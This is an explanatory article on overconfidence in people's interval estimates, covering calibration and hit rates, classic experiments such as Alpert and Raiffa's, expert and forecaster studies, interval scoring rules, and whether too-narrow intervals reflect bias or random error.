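# Overconfidence in interval estimates and the option-fixation account of it

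## What does it mean for an interval estimate to be overconfident?

An interval estimate is a lower and an upper bound that a person gives for a quantity whose true value they do not know, such as an arrival time or a stranger's age. Organisations base budgets, production plans and safety analyses on them. Psychologists and decision analysts have studied them since at least the early 1970s, usually by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer and then checking it against the truth. Most people's ranges are far too narrow. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) put the share that contain the true value at between 30% and 60%.

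Ranges that are too narrow can lead to expensive mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues retell the case of a large American manufacturer that planned a new factory around its marketing staff's range of likely sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet the demand. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, raised a similar worry about a $3 million study of nuclear power safety, whose analysts set low and high limits on failure rates at each level of the calculation. If the range is too narrow at several levels, the errors compound instead of cancelling.

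### From one interval to calibration

Someone asked how long the Nile is might say they are 90% sure the length is between 5,000 and 6,000 kilometres. The 90% is the confidence level, the stated probability that the interval contains the true value. Reference works usually put the length at about 6,650 kilometres, which is outside this interval.

A single miss is little evidence of overconfidence, because a person who is rightly 90% sure will still miss one time in ten. Researchers therefore look at a set of intervals and calculate the hit rate, which is the share that contain the true value. They usually count a true value that falls exactly on a bound as a hit. The person making the estimates, usually called the judge, is well calibrated if the hit rate matches the confidence level, so that about 90 of every 100 intervals at the 90% level contain the true value. If only 50 do, the judge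 is overconfident by 40 percentage points, and if 97 do, the judge is underconfident.

Calibration applies to any statement with a probability attached. Lichtenstein and colleagues define a judge as well calibrated if, over the long run, 80% of the propositions to which the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. They also point out that one can reword any question about a quantity as a question about a proposition, such as whether the population of Brazil exceeds 85 million. A person who could assign a probability to every such proposition about Brazil's population would have given a whole subjective probability distribution, the set of probabilities that a person assigns to all possible values of a quantity.

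The ends of an interval are two points of that distribution. Each point is a fractile, a value below which a given share of the distribution lies. If a manager thinks there is a 25% chance that a repair will take less than four hours, four hours is the manager's 25th fractile. The 50th fractile is the median, and the person thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below it.

Suppose the person with the Nile estimate has a 10th fractile of 5,100 kilometres and a 90th fractile of 5,900. They believe there is a 10% chance that the river is shorter than 5,100 kilometres and a 10% chance that it is longer than 5,900, which leaves 80% for the range in between. An 80% interval with equal tails therefore runs from the 10th to the 90th fractile, and a 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th. Equal tails are a convention. The range from the 5th to the 85th fractile also holds 80% of the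 distribution, and the confidence level alone does not determine which range a person should report.

The Nile has only one length, so there is no real-world spread to compare such a distribution with. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* with the year of Mozart's birth, where the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from the judge's lack of knowledge. "Too narrow" can therefore only mean too narrow for the judge's accuracy over many questions.

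Other questions do have a real distribution behind them. Soll and colleagues ask about the daily commute of one randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia, and census data show how commutes there vary. A judge whose distribution had the true amount of variation but the wrong typical commute would still be overconfident. A calibrated judge has to allow both for the differences between commuters and for their own ignorance of how commutes are distributed, so a distribution can be wider than the real one and still be too narrow.

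### Overconfidence on two-alternative questions

Much of the research on overconfidence uses two-alternative questions, which offer one right and one wrong answer, rather than intervals. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, give the example of Shakespeare's birthplace, with Stratford-on-Avon and London as the choices. The wrong answer, here London, is called the foil. The respondent picks an answer and then states a probability between 50% and 100% that it is correct. The scale starts at 50% because a blind guess between two answers is right half the time.

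Overconfidence on a test of this kind is the mean stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. Someone who averages 80% confidence over 100 questions and gets 70 right is overconfident by 10 points. The measure is crude because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a person answers equal numbers of questions with 60% and 90% confidence, and gets 70% of the first group and 80% of the second right, the difference is zero, though neither group of answers is calibrated. Researchers therefore also draw a calibration curve, which plots the proportion of correct answers at each level of stated confidence.

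The difference between the two formats matters because Sieck and colleagues tested their account of overconfidence on two-alternative questions. They propose that people build a case for the answer that feels more familiar and neglect the other. An interval question doesn't present a second answer to neglect.

### Three things called overconfidence

The word also covers several different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the research literature into three kinds:

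- Overestimation is thinking that one has done better than one has. A student who believes they got five of ten quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated their score.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people. A student who guesses that their score was the best in the class, when half the class beat it, has overplaced themselves.
- Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's estimate is accurate. It shows as intervals that are too narrow, or equally as a subjective probability distribution with less spread than the person's knowledge warrants.

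About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement. Researchers had often assumed that all three had the same psychological causes, but Moore and Healy showed how easily one can occur without another.

Suppose 100 students have just taken a ten-question quiz, and each is at least 90% sure of having scored below five. If 20 of them scored above five, the group is overprecise, even though those 20 were too pessimistic about their scores. Overprecision therefore need not involve a high opinion of oneself.

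Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but rank themselves below others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their performance but rank themselves above others. Moore and Healy explain this by proposing that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects to get five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and everyone scores two. With only a vague sense of how it went, the student might guess three for themselves and, knowing even less about the rest of the class, four for the others. They have then overestimated their own score and wrongly concluded that they did worse than average.

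Two-alternative questions cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy use the example of asking whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure they answered correctly overestimates their performance and is also too certain about absinthe. A person also cannot be too sure that they answered incorrectly, because they would then be too sure of the other answer. Interval estimates avoid this problem. A person can give far too narrow a range for the length of the Nile without any view of how well they are doing on the test, and the hit rate then measures overprecision.

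### How many intervals a hit rate needs

With few intervals, a hit rate depends heavily on luck. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives ten 90% intervals, each with an independent 90% chance of containing the truth. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution, so the judge gets all ten hits about 35% of the time, exactly nine about 39%, exactly eight about 19%, and seven or fewer about 7%. Among 100 such judges, around seven would therefore look clearly overconfident on a ten-question test.

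The opposite mistake is more common. A judge whose 90% intervals really contain the truth only 70% of the time will still catch nine or ten out of ten in about 15% of such tests, and will come away looking fine. More questions shrink both errors:

| Number of intervals | Chance that a calibrated judge hits 70% or fewer | Chance that a judge with a true rate of 70% hits 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
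| 10 | 7% | 15% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 40 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

McKenzie and colleagues gave each of their participants 40 questions and told them to expect about four misses.

Most studies pool answers from many people, but a thousand answers from 100 people to the same ten questions are not a thousand independent tests. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a short list may happen to contain several deceptive items that most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. The only solution is to ask more questions, rather than more people, and preferably questions that nobody picked for being tricky.

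A large and stable gap between confidence and hit rate does not by itself prove bad reasoning. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that we should sometimes expect rational people to deviate from calibration. On this view, researchers should first work out how far a rational person would deviate on a given test, then compare people's answers with that prediction. Dorst makes the argument for questions with two possible answers and suggests that it also applies to intervals. Here, "overconfident" means that a judge's confidence exceeds their hit rate, whatever the cause.

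### Paying for width

A judge asked for 90% intervals can cheat by giving useless intervals that still have a hit rate of exactly 90%. The judge answers "between zero and a trillion" to nine questions out of ten, and for the tenth gives a very narrow interval that is certain to miss.

McKenzie and colleagues define an interval's error as the distance from its midpoint to the true value. An interval hits, meaning it contains the true value, when its error is no more than half its width. A judge can therefore raise the hit rate by learning more, which brings the midpoints closer to the truth, or by widening the intervals. The hit rate alone does not show which of these happened.

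McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $500,000, both are right, but the narrow one is much more useful. If it sells for $525,000, the narrow one is wrong, but they expect that many people would still prefer it.

The interval score puts this preference into a formula. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. They write it as a reward, with a minus sign in front. With the sign reversed it becomes a penalty, and lower is better. Let l be the lower bound, u the upper bound and x the true value, and let α be the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.10 for a 90% interval. The score is then:

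- (u − l) if x lies inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x lies below l
- (u − l) + (2/α)(x − u) if x lies above u

At the 90% level 2/α is 20, so each unit by which the interval misses adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. Suppose both house estimates are 90% intervals and the house sells for $525,000. The narrow interval is $40,000 wide and misses by $5,000, so it scores 40,000 + 20 × 5,000 = 140,000. The wide interval contains the price, so its score is its width, 600,000. The narrow interval has the better, lower score, and would keep it until the price reached $548,000.

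The factor 2/α gives judges a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a judge considers raising the upper bound by one dollar. This adds 1 to the penalty for width, but it lowers the penalty for missing by 20 whenever the truth lies above the bound, so the average reduction is 20 times the probability of that happening. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score until the judge thinks this probability is only 5%. The same reasoning holds for the lower bound, so a judge gets the best expected score by reporting their true 5th and 95th fractiles, which is the 90% interval with equal tails. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

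Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation in which neither the hit rate nor the average width identified the best forecasts. They compared three methods of making 95% intervals on 100,000 forecasts of an artificial random process. All three had hit rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. Their average widths were 3.79, 4.00 and 5.45, and their average penalties were 10.64, 9.55 and 16.09. The narrowest method had a higher average penalty than the middle one because it shrank its interval to a single point just when the process was hardest to predict.

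The interval score has limits as a measure of overconfidence. It mixes how much a judge knows with how well the judge gauges that knowledge, so a well-informed but overconfident expert can score better than a calibrated novice. It is also in the units of the quantity being estimated, so averaging a penalty in kilometres with one in dollars makes sense only after rescaling. A single bad miss can also dominate the average over a short list of questions.

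## How often do people's intervals miss the true value?

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard University circulated a draft, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which they published in 1982. Much of the later work on interval estimates builds on it. In a 1976 review of the field, Lichtenstein and colleagues called it "surely the most referenced rough draft in the literature of decision making".

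Alpert and Raiffa's participants were students on Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity they gave the 25th, 50th and 75th fractiles, and two extreme values, one low and one high. Their 50% intervals, from the 25th to the 75th fractile, contained the truth only about a third of the time. The extreme values did even worse. Alpert and Raiffa worded the request for them differently for each of four groups:

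| Extreme values the students gave | Share of true values that should lie outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th fractiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th fractiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | No fixed share | 38% |

When students named a minimum and a maximum possible value, nearly half of the true values fell outside that range. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. The range from the 0.1st to the 99.9th fractile should miss the true value a tenth as often as the range from the 1st to the 99th, but it missed almost as often.

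Alpert and Raiffa then tried training three more groups. Each group answered questions about ten quantities, received a long report on how they had done, and read a plea to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" before answering questions about ten new quantities. In two of the groups, the share of true values outside the 98% intervals fell from 39% to 23%. In the third, the only one with students from outside the business school, it fell from 21% to 9%. Even after training, the intervals missed between four and twelve times as often as the intended 2%.

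Alpert and Raiffa did not think that telling people to widen their ranges was enough, because the right amount of widening varied so much between questions and people. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes this reservation in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) and adds that a person who knows that intervals tend to be too narrow may already have widened theirs, and can't tell whether they have gone far enough.

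Advising people to check their intervals can backfire. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Hession and McCarthy, who asked 37 graduate students about 55 quantities and urged them to check that their 50% intervals held half of the probability. Most students who changed their answers after checking made these intervals narrower. Only 25% of true values fell inside the 50% intervals, and 47% fell outside the 98% intervals.

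Lack of information doesn't fully explain the misses either. In 1973, Brown gave 31 people historical data with each of 14 questions. For example, when he asked what the American consumer price index would be in December 1970, he supplied its value for every quarter since 1962. The participants' 98% intervals still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest figure in the data would have contained the true value.

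### Questions drawn at random

The choice of questions affects the result. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's ten quantities were about the students themselves, such as the proportion who preferred bourbon to Scotch. On these two, 58% of the 50% intervals contained the truth, slightly too many, and the extreme ranges missed only 17% of the time. Selvidge, in 1975, used only questions of this kind, and her participants' 98% intervals missed 10% of the time.

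Researchers may make people look overconfident by picking tricky questions, even unintentionally. People who write quizzes like interesting facts, and facts are often interesting because they are surprising. Suppose a person's 90% intervals would contain the true populations of 180 of the 200 cities on a list, which is perfect calibration. A researcher who picked the 20 cities with the most unexpected populations might find that the intervals missed all 20.

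Random sampling removes this problem. If the researcher draws 40 of the 200 cities at random, the person's intervals should contain the true value for about 36 of them, because surprising cities will make up roughly the same share of the sample as of the whole list. A random sample can still contain too many surprising cities, but it is as likely to contain too few.

In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) took a fair sample of questions from whole domains of knowledge. Fewer than 45% of the answers fell inside people's 90% intervals, but people showed little overconfidence on two-alternative questions about the same domains. The objection that trick questions produce the overconfidence therefore has some force for two-alternative questions, where fair sampling removed much of it, but cannot explain the interval results. Any theory that explains both kinds of overconfidence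 in the same way also has to account for why the effect is small in one format and very large in the other.

Random sampling guards against odd questions within a domain, but researchers still have to choose the domain, and people's intervals miss much more often in some domains than in others. In 1974, Pitz asked people to divide the possible values of a quantity into three equally likely ranges, so the middle range should have contained a third of the true values. It contained 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, which means the ranges for ages were too wide. Pitz had expected participants to know more about famous people than about populations, and he thought that knowing more would let them estimate an answer in several ways and so notice their own uncertainty.

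### Experts and novices

If knowledge helps, experts should be better calibrated than students answering trivia questions, but early evidence was hard to interpret. Russo and Schoemaker found in 1992 that the 90% and 95% intervals of professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time, but they had no novices for comparison. Tomassini and colleagues found in 1982 that auditors did much better. The auditors' 98% intervals for balances in financial statements contained the true value 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were too wide. However, the experimenters had given these auditors detailed training in probability, so their expertise in auditing may not have been the reason.

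McKenzie and colleagues tested each participant as both an expert and a novice. They recruited 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals from companies such as Hewlett-Packard and IBM. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 quantities related to the university, on which the students were the experts, and 20 related to the IT industry, on which the professionals were the experts.

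The two groups differed in age, income and education, and the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. Simply comparing the groups would have mixed these differences with the effect of expertise. The crossed design let the researchers test whether each group did relatively better on its own subject.

Half of the questions on each subject asked for a percentage, such as the share of UCSD students who were graduate students. On these, experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experts knew more, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, but they also gave narrower intervals, and the two effects cancelled out.

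The other questions asked for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates. Experts had a higher hit rate on these, 43% against the novices' 36%, but still missed more than half of the true values. The midpoints of their intervals were again closer to the truth, but this time their intervals were no narrower than the novices'. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference in hit rates to the size of the numbers. The true values averaged over 27 billion for the IT questions and about 12,000 for the university ones, and they suspect that students could not make their intervals wide enough for the larger numbers. They expect that experts and novices will usually have equal hit rates.

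McKenzie and colleagues then asked 136 other students to look at the percentage questions and predict how often each group's intervals had contained the truth:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Actual hit rate, percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
| Actual hit rate, quantity questions | 43% | 36% |
| Hit rate that other students predicted, percentage questions | 75% | 48% |

The students' predictions for novices were quite accurate, but their predictions for experts were far too high, even though they correctly expected experts to give narrower intervals with better midpoints. An expert's range may therefore be no more likely to contain the truth than a novice's, but it will probably be more informative and closer to the right answer.

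The experiment tested knowledge of a subject rather than practice at making estimates about it. Students know their university well but rarely have to estimate how many of its undergraduates come from San Diego. People who make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the outcome might do better.

### Do people believe their own intervals?

The students who predicted a hit rate of 48% for novices' 90% intervals evidently knew that such intervals often miss the true value. People also have some of this insight about their own intervals. McKenzie and colleagues cite several studies in which people gave intervals and then estimated how many contained the true value. The estimates usually fell between the confidence level and the actual hit rate. For example, a person might give ten 90% intervals and estimate that six contain the true value when only four do.

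This suggests that a hit rate of 40% overstates how wrong people are. The person in this example is overconfident by 50 percentage points relative to the confidence level the researcher asked for, but by only 20 relative to their own later estimate.

Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003), in *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*, asked participants how many of their own intervals, and how many of other people's, contained the right answer. They also offered payment for good performance. Together, the frequency questions and the payments cut measured overconfidence by about 65%. The economists concluded that much of the overconfidence usually found comes from the way researchers ask for answers. They think people are deeply averse to giving wide intervals because, in ordinary conversation, a wide range is accurate but not very useful.

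About a third of the overconfidence still remained. The 65% reduction reflects both the frequency questions and the payments, so it does not show the effect of money alone. An earlier experiment by Pickhardt and Wallace suggests that incentives may have little effect. They gave some of their students course credit for performing well, which made no difference to how often the true values fell outside the students' extreme fractiles.

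Another possibility is that people ignore the confidence level when they choose their bounds. In *A closer look at the interval production task*, Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016) varied the requested level and found that it had no effect on how confident people felt in their intervals. Measured against this felt confidence, overconfidence was moderate. This fits Alpert and Raiffa's first experiment, where 99.8% intervals missed almost as often as 98% intervals. Soll and Klayman (2004) got wider intervals by asking for the two bounds separately, so the wording of the request also matters.

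People who give ten 90% intervals but expect four of them to miss the true value are less overconfident than the intervals suggest. But a manager who gets one of these intervals from a colleague can't see those doubts, and will plan as though the true value is almost certain to be inside it.

### Working forecasters

Professional forecasters have reputations to protect and find out what happened, and the best of them give intervals that contain the true value about as often as they should. Murphy and Winkler asked weather forecasters for 50% and 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that in two experiments, with 132 and 432 forecasts, the temperature fell inside the 75% intervals 73% and 79% of the time, and inside the 50% intervals 45% and 54% of the time.

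Weather forecasters are not always well calibrated, though. In 1971 Staël von Holstein asked 28 participants, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues also count as weather forecasters, to assign probabilities to ranges of temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead. Across 1,269 forecasts, about 30% of outcomes fell outside the implied 98% intervals. His participants had to forecast further ahead and gave their answers in a different format, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

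There is some evidence that people's intervals miss more often when they forecast further ahead. Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students run a simulated factory and forecast events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The students' 98% intervals missed 7% of the time for events one day ahead, 24% for two days and 32% for three. They did not widen their intervals enough as the future became less certain, and they got no better over the 17 days of the game.

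Economists show a similar pattern. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks professional forecasters to assign probabilities to ranges of growth and inflation, such as growth of 1–2% or 2–3%. In a New York Fed blog post, *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), the economist Marco Del Negro analysed the answers from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts less than three months ahead, the forecasters tended to overestimate how wrong they would be. At longer horizons they were overconfident, with errors two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty.

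To compare this with the laboratory results, suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the forecaster's stated distribution has only half the spread it should have. A 90% interval then extends 1.64 stated standard deviations on either side of the centre, which is only 0.82 true standard deviations, so it contains the outcome 59% of the time. With a quarter of the right spread, it contains the outcome 32% of the time. On these assumptions, working economists forecasting a year or so ahead do about as badly as students answering general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Nile.

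Other researchers examined 16,559 forecasts from the same survey using a different method and got a similar result. The economists were 53% sure of their predictions on average but were right less than a quarter of the time.

Results from this survey depend partly on its design. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, point out that the organisers have changed the width of the ranges over the years, and that measured uncertainty shifts when they do. Most earlier studies ignored these breaks. Wide ranges could make a forecaster who is nearly certain of the outcome look less certain, because the analyst sees only a large probability on a wide range. This gives more reason to doubt the underconfidence at short horizons than the overconfidence at long ones.

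Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, use "overconfidence" in a related sense, to mean too much trust in private information. They split the changes in each economist's forecasts into those that followed from public information and the rest, and they attribute the biases in the forecasts to this overconfidence. Their analysis does not give a hit rate, but an economist who overrates a private signal would think a narrow range justified.

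### One interval at a time

Almost all of these results pool answers to many questions, and a pooled hit rate can hide differences between people. If a group's 90% intervals contain the true value half the time, everyone might have a hit rate of 50%, or half the people might have a hit rate of 90% and the other half 10%. These two cases would need very different remedies.

Glaser, Langer and Weber (2013), in *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found a way to judge each interval separately. They used knowledge questions, real financial time series and charts they generated artificially. They calculated the implied probability mass of each interval, which is the probability that the outcome will fall inside it.

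Suppose a computer draws a chart of a made-up share price, and the next change in the price comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. A participant gives a 90% interval for the next price that runs from 10 points below the expected price to 10 points above it. That interval has a 68% chance of containing the next price, so the participant is overconfident by 22 percentage points. This figure doesn't depend on whether the next price falls inside the interval, so the researcher does not need dozens of answers to average out luck.

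Artificial charts also remove differences in knowledge, because everyone sees the same chart and nobody can know anything else about an invented company. Glaser and colleagues still found overconfidence, which they argue is hard to reconcile with rational behaviour. They also tested the usual explanation, that people differ in knowledge and make random errors in their answers, and found that it could not explain the pattern.

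Their participants included students, professional traders and investment bankers. Some people were consistently more overconfident than others, over time and on different measures, so a group's average hit rate hides real differences between its members. Klayman and colleagues had also found that overconfidence varies from person to person, and that men's intervals were more overconfident than women's. A person's own record is therefore a better guide to the reliability of their estimates than the laboratory average.

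## Are the intervals too narrow on average, or only set with random error?

A colleague whose 80% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time may have a bias, consistently setting the bounds too close together. Or the widths may be right on average but vary randomly, so that the interval is too wide on one question and too narrow on the next. This random error also lowers the hit rate, because the wide intervals only partly make up for the narrow ones. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, worked out how much overconfidence could come from this source.

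### Why errors that cancel still cost hits

Their example is the year of Charles Darwin's birth. Suppose a judge's knowledge justifies an 80% interval from 1800 to 1840, and the judge's subjective probability distribution is normal, with a mean of 1820 and a standard deviation of 15.6 years. If the judge carelessly reports an interval ten years shorter, from 1805 to 1835, it contains only 66% of the probability. An interval ten years longer, from 1795 to 1845, contains 89%. A judge who makes each mistake half the time gives intervals of the right width on average, but the short ones lose 14 percentage points and the long ones gain only 9, so the hit rate is about 78%.

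The loss is larger than the gain because the curve falls away on both sides of its central peak. The years the judge cuts off lie closer to the centre than the years the judge adds, so they hold more probability. The same is true of any distribution with a single central peak.

The size of the loss depends on the size of the errors and on the confidence level. The table gives the hit rates that follow from a normal curve if half of a person's intervals are too narrow by some proportion and the other half are too wide by the same proportion:

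| Confidence level | Errors of 25% of the width | Errors of 50% | Errors of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 48% | 45% |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| 90% | 87% | 79% | 66% |
| 98% | 96% | 88% | 72% |

At the 50% level, even large random errors lower the hit rate only slightly, because the curve is fairly flat between the shorter and longer bounds. Errors of 75% would make some intervals seven times as wide as others, but even these do not lower hit rates to those of Alpert and Raiffa's students, which were about a third at the 50% level and 54% at the 98% level.

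Judges can also put the whole interval in the wrong place, for example at 1810 to 1850. On average, this lowers the chance of capturing the truth no more than getting the width wrong does. An interval misses when the truth is below its lower bound or above its upper bound, and the chances of these two misses add up. Errors of ten years in each bound, equally often up and down, therefore lower the Darwin interval's average chance of containing the truth to 71%, whether the two bounds move together, in opposite directions or independently.

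### Comparing expected errors with actual errors

Bias and random error both lower the hit rate, so Soll and Klayman needed a measure that would respond to bias but not to random error. They compared the size of the error that people's bounds implied with the size of the error people actually made.

Every interval implies an expected distance between the judge's central estimate and the true value. For a normal curve and an 80% interval, this distance is about 31% of the interval's width, so the 40-year interval for Darwin's birth implies that the judge expects to be off by about 12.5 years on average. The mean expected absolute deviation, or MEAD, is the average of these expected distances over a set of questions. The mean absolute deviation, or MAD, is the average distance observed between the central estimates and the true values. Darwin was born in 1809, so a central estimate of 1820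 would be counted in the MAD as a distance of 11 years.

The ratio MEAD/MAD tests this by dividing the average error that people's intervals imply by their actual average error. A ratio of 1 means the intervals are the right width on average, and a lower ratio means they are too narrow. Suppose a judge gives 80% intervals that are 40 years wide for 50 birth years. On a normal curve, those intervals imply an average error of about 12.5 years. If the true years are 25 years from the central estimates on average, the ratio is 0.5, and the intervals should have been about 80 years wide. At half the right width, they would contain the true year about 48% of the time instead of 80%.

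Random errors in width don't affect this ratio if they cancel out. Intervals of 30 and 50 years imply expected distances of 9.3 and 15.6 years, which average 12.5 years, the same as a 40-year interval implies. A judge who sets widths with random error but no bias will have a ratio of about 1 and a hit rate somewhat below 80%. A judge whose intervals are too narrow on average will have a ratio below 1.

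The calculation needs a central estimate, which people do not always give. McKenzie and colleagues defend using the midpoint of the interval instead, because Soll and Klayman got similar results with midpoints and with people's stated medians, as did Yaniv and Foster (1997) with midpoints and best guesses. The midpoint may be a poor substitute when the estimate is close to a natural limit such as zero and the interval is lopsided, but McKenzie and colleagues suspect such cases are rare.

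Random errors in where people place their intervals can lower the ratio. If the judge of Darwin's birth year shifted the interval ten years up or down at random, the average distance from the truth would rise from 12.5 to about 15 years, and the ratio would fall to 0.83. The test would then treat random error as a bias towards narrowness. This is reasonable if the question is whether the intervals suit the judge's accuracy, since a person whose best guesses vary randomly should give wider intervals. But a ratio below 1 does not show that the person was trying to express too much certainty.

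### Do wide intervals hit more often?

The correlation between an interval's width and whether it contains the true value is a separate check for random error. If widths vary because of carelessness, wider intervals should contain the true value more often than narrower ones. In the Darwin example, half the intervals are 30 years wide and contain the true value 66% of the time, and half are 50 years wide and contain it 89% of the time. The correlation is about 0.27.

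Widths also vary for good reasons. A person should give a wider interval for the birth year of an obscure composer than for Darwin's. A calibrated judge's wide and narrow intervals hit equally often, so the correlation between width and hits is zero. It is also zero for a judge who responds properly to differences in knowledge but makes every interval half as wide as it should be, because that judge hits 48% of the time on both easy and hard questions. A low hit rate therefore suggests bias if there is no correlation, and suggests that random error contributes if the correlation is clearly positive.

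People's interval widths seem to carry some information. McKenzie and colleagues report that in Yaniv and Foster's experiments, judges gave narrower intervals when their midpoints were closer to the truth, and hit rates stayed roughly constant as a result. However, Önkal and colleagues found in 2003 that foreign exchange experts made better point forecasts than novices but gave intervals of about the same width.

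The correlation can also hide a good deal of random error. If people widen their intervals for hard questions, but not by enough, their widest intervals will miss most often, which lowers the correlation. It is therefore better as a supplement to MEAD/MAD than as a replacement for it.

### How much is bias and how much is random error?

The ratio can be used to divide overconfidence into a part due to bias and a part that may be due to random error. Suppose a group's 80% intervals contain the truth 40% of the time, so its overconfidence is 40 points, and its ratio is 0.5. Without random error in their widths, intervals half as wide as they should be would contain the truth 48% of the time, so bias accounts for 32 of the 40 points. Random error can account for the remaining 8.

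In a 2003 draft of their article, Soll and Klayman put the contribution of random error at between −1 and 12 percentage points. The estimate can fall slightly below zero because the data are limited, and the hit rate can by chance be a little higher than expected from the ratio. Bias accounted for most of the rest of the overconfidence, except in their second experiment. In the published article, they also conclude that variability in the widths can produce overconfidence, but that the main cause is that the intervals are systematically too narrow for what people know.

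According to the published article, the intervals in the worst cases were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Under a normal distribution, an 80% interval that narrow would contain the truth 39% of the time. Overconfidence varies too much between subjects and ways of asking for 40% to serve as a general correction factor.

The distinction between bias and random error matters when correcting an interval after the fact. Gelman has proposed multiplying the width of an intuitive interval by a constant factor. This suits a bias, since doubling a person's intervals solves the problem if they are reliably half as wide as they should be. It does not remove random error, because an interval that was too narrow compared with the person's others remains so after doubling. The psychologist Jon Baron replied to Gelman that no mathematical method would fix the problem consistently, though some psychological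 manipulations might help a lot. A constant factor is also difficult to apply because the bias varies.

### A 90% interval as two 95% judgments

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson proposed in 1999 that random error could cause far more overconfidence than the Darwin example suggests. In their model, a person who gives a 90% interval is 95% confident that the true value is above the lower bound and 95% confident that it is below the upper bound. If people's 95% judgments are right less than 95% of the time, the errors at both bounds reduce the share of intervals that contain the true value.

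Random error can easily make such judgments look overconfident when people choose their own confidence. Suppose someone assesses 1,400 statements, and their knowledge warrants 75% confidence in 1,200 of them and 95% in the other 200. Their reports are noisy but unbiased: half are correct, a quarter are 20 points too low and a quarter are 20 points too high, with a ceiling of 100%. They will report 95% confidence in 400 statements, but 300 of those warrant only 75% and were pushed up by random error. About 320 of the 400, or 80%, will be true.

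This is regression to the mean. When a researcher selects the most confident answers, many of them are included because of an upward error in confidence, so their accuracy is closer to the average than the stated confidence implies. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that psychologists had paid too little attention to regression and similar statistical effects when interpreting answers to general-knowledge questions.

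If the 80% figure applies to each bound of an interval, the truth falls below the lower bound 20% of the time and above the upper bound 20% of the time. It can't do both at once, so the model predicts a hit rate of about 60% for 90% intervals, which is at the top of the range researchers usually find. The model would also explain, without assuming any bias in how people think about intervals, why the same people can be fairly well calibrated on two-alternative questions and very overconfident on intervals.

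The trouble with this argument is that the confidence level of an interval is fixed. Regression arises because the researcher sorts judgments by reported confidence, which contains error. A researcher who asks for 90% intervals gets a lower and an upper bound for every question, so error can't move a judgment into the 95% group. The errors affect where the bounds fall instead. Some bounds will be too close to the centre and others too far out, and these errors would cancel completely if not for the asymmetry in the Darwin example.

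That asymmetry has a much weaker effect than regression. Suppose that bounds meant for the 5th and 95th fractiles are a quarter too close to the centre half of the time and a quarter too far out the other half. The truth then lies beyond a given bound 11% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second, or about 6.5% on average. The interval therefore misses 13% of the time, compared with the intended 10% and the 40% that the two-judgment model predicts. To bring the hit rate down to 60%, half of the intervals would have to be about a sixth of the right width and the other half nearly twice the right width.

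The two-judgment model could still be right if people choose each bound by considering candidate values in order and stopping at the first that feels certain enough. For the upper bound on Darwin's birth year, someone might start at 1820 and consider later and later years until they reach one that they feel 95% sure he was born before. If this feeling of certainty fluctuates, they will tend to stop too early, because one upward error is enough to end the search. Random errors in judging the candidate years would then produce bounds that are consistently too close to the centre. MEAD/MAD would register this as bias, and the ratio alone could not show that random error caused it.

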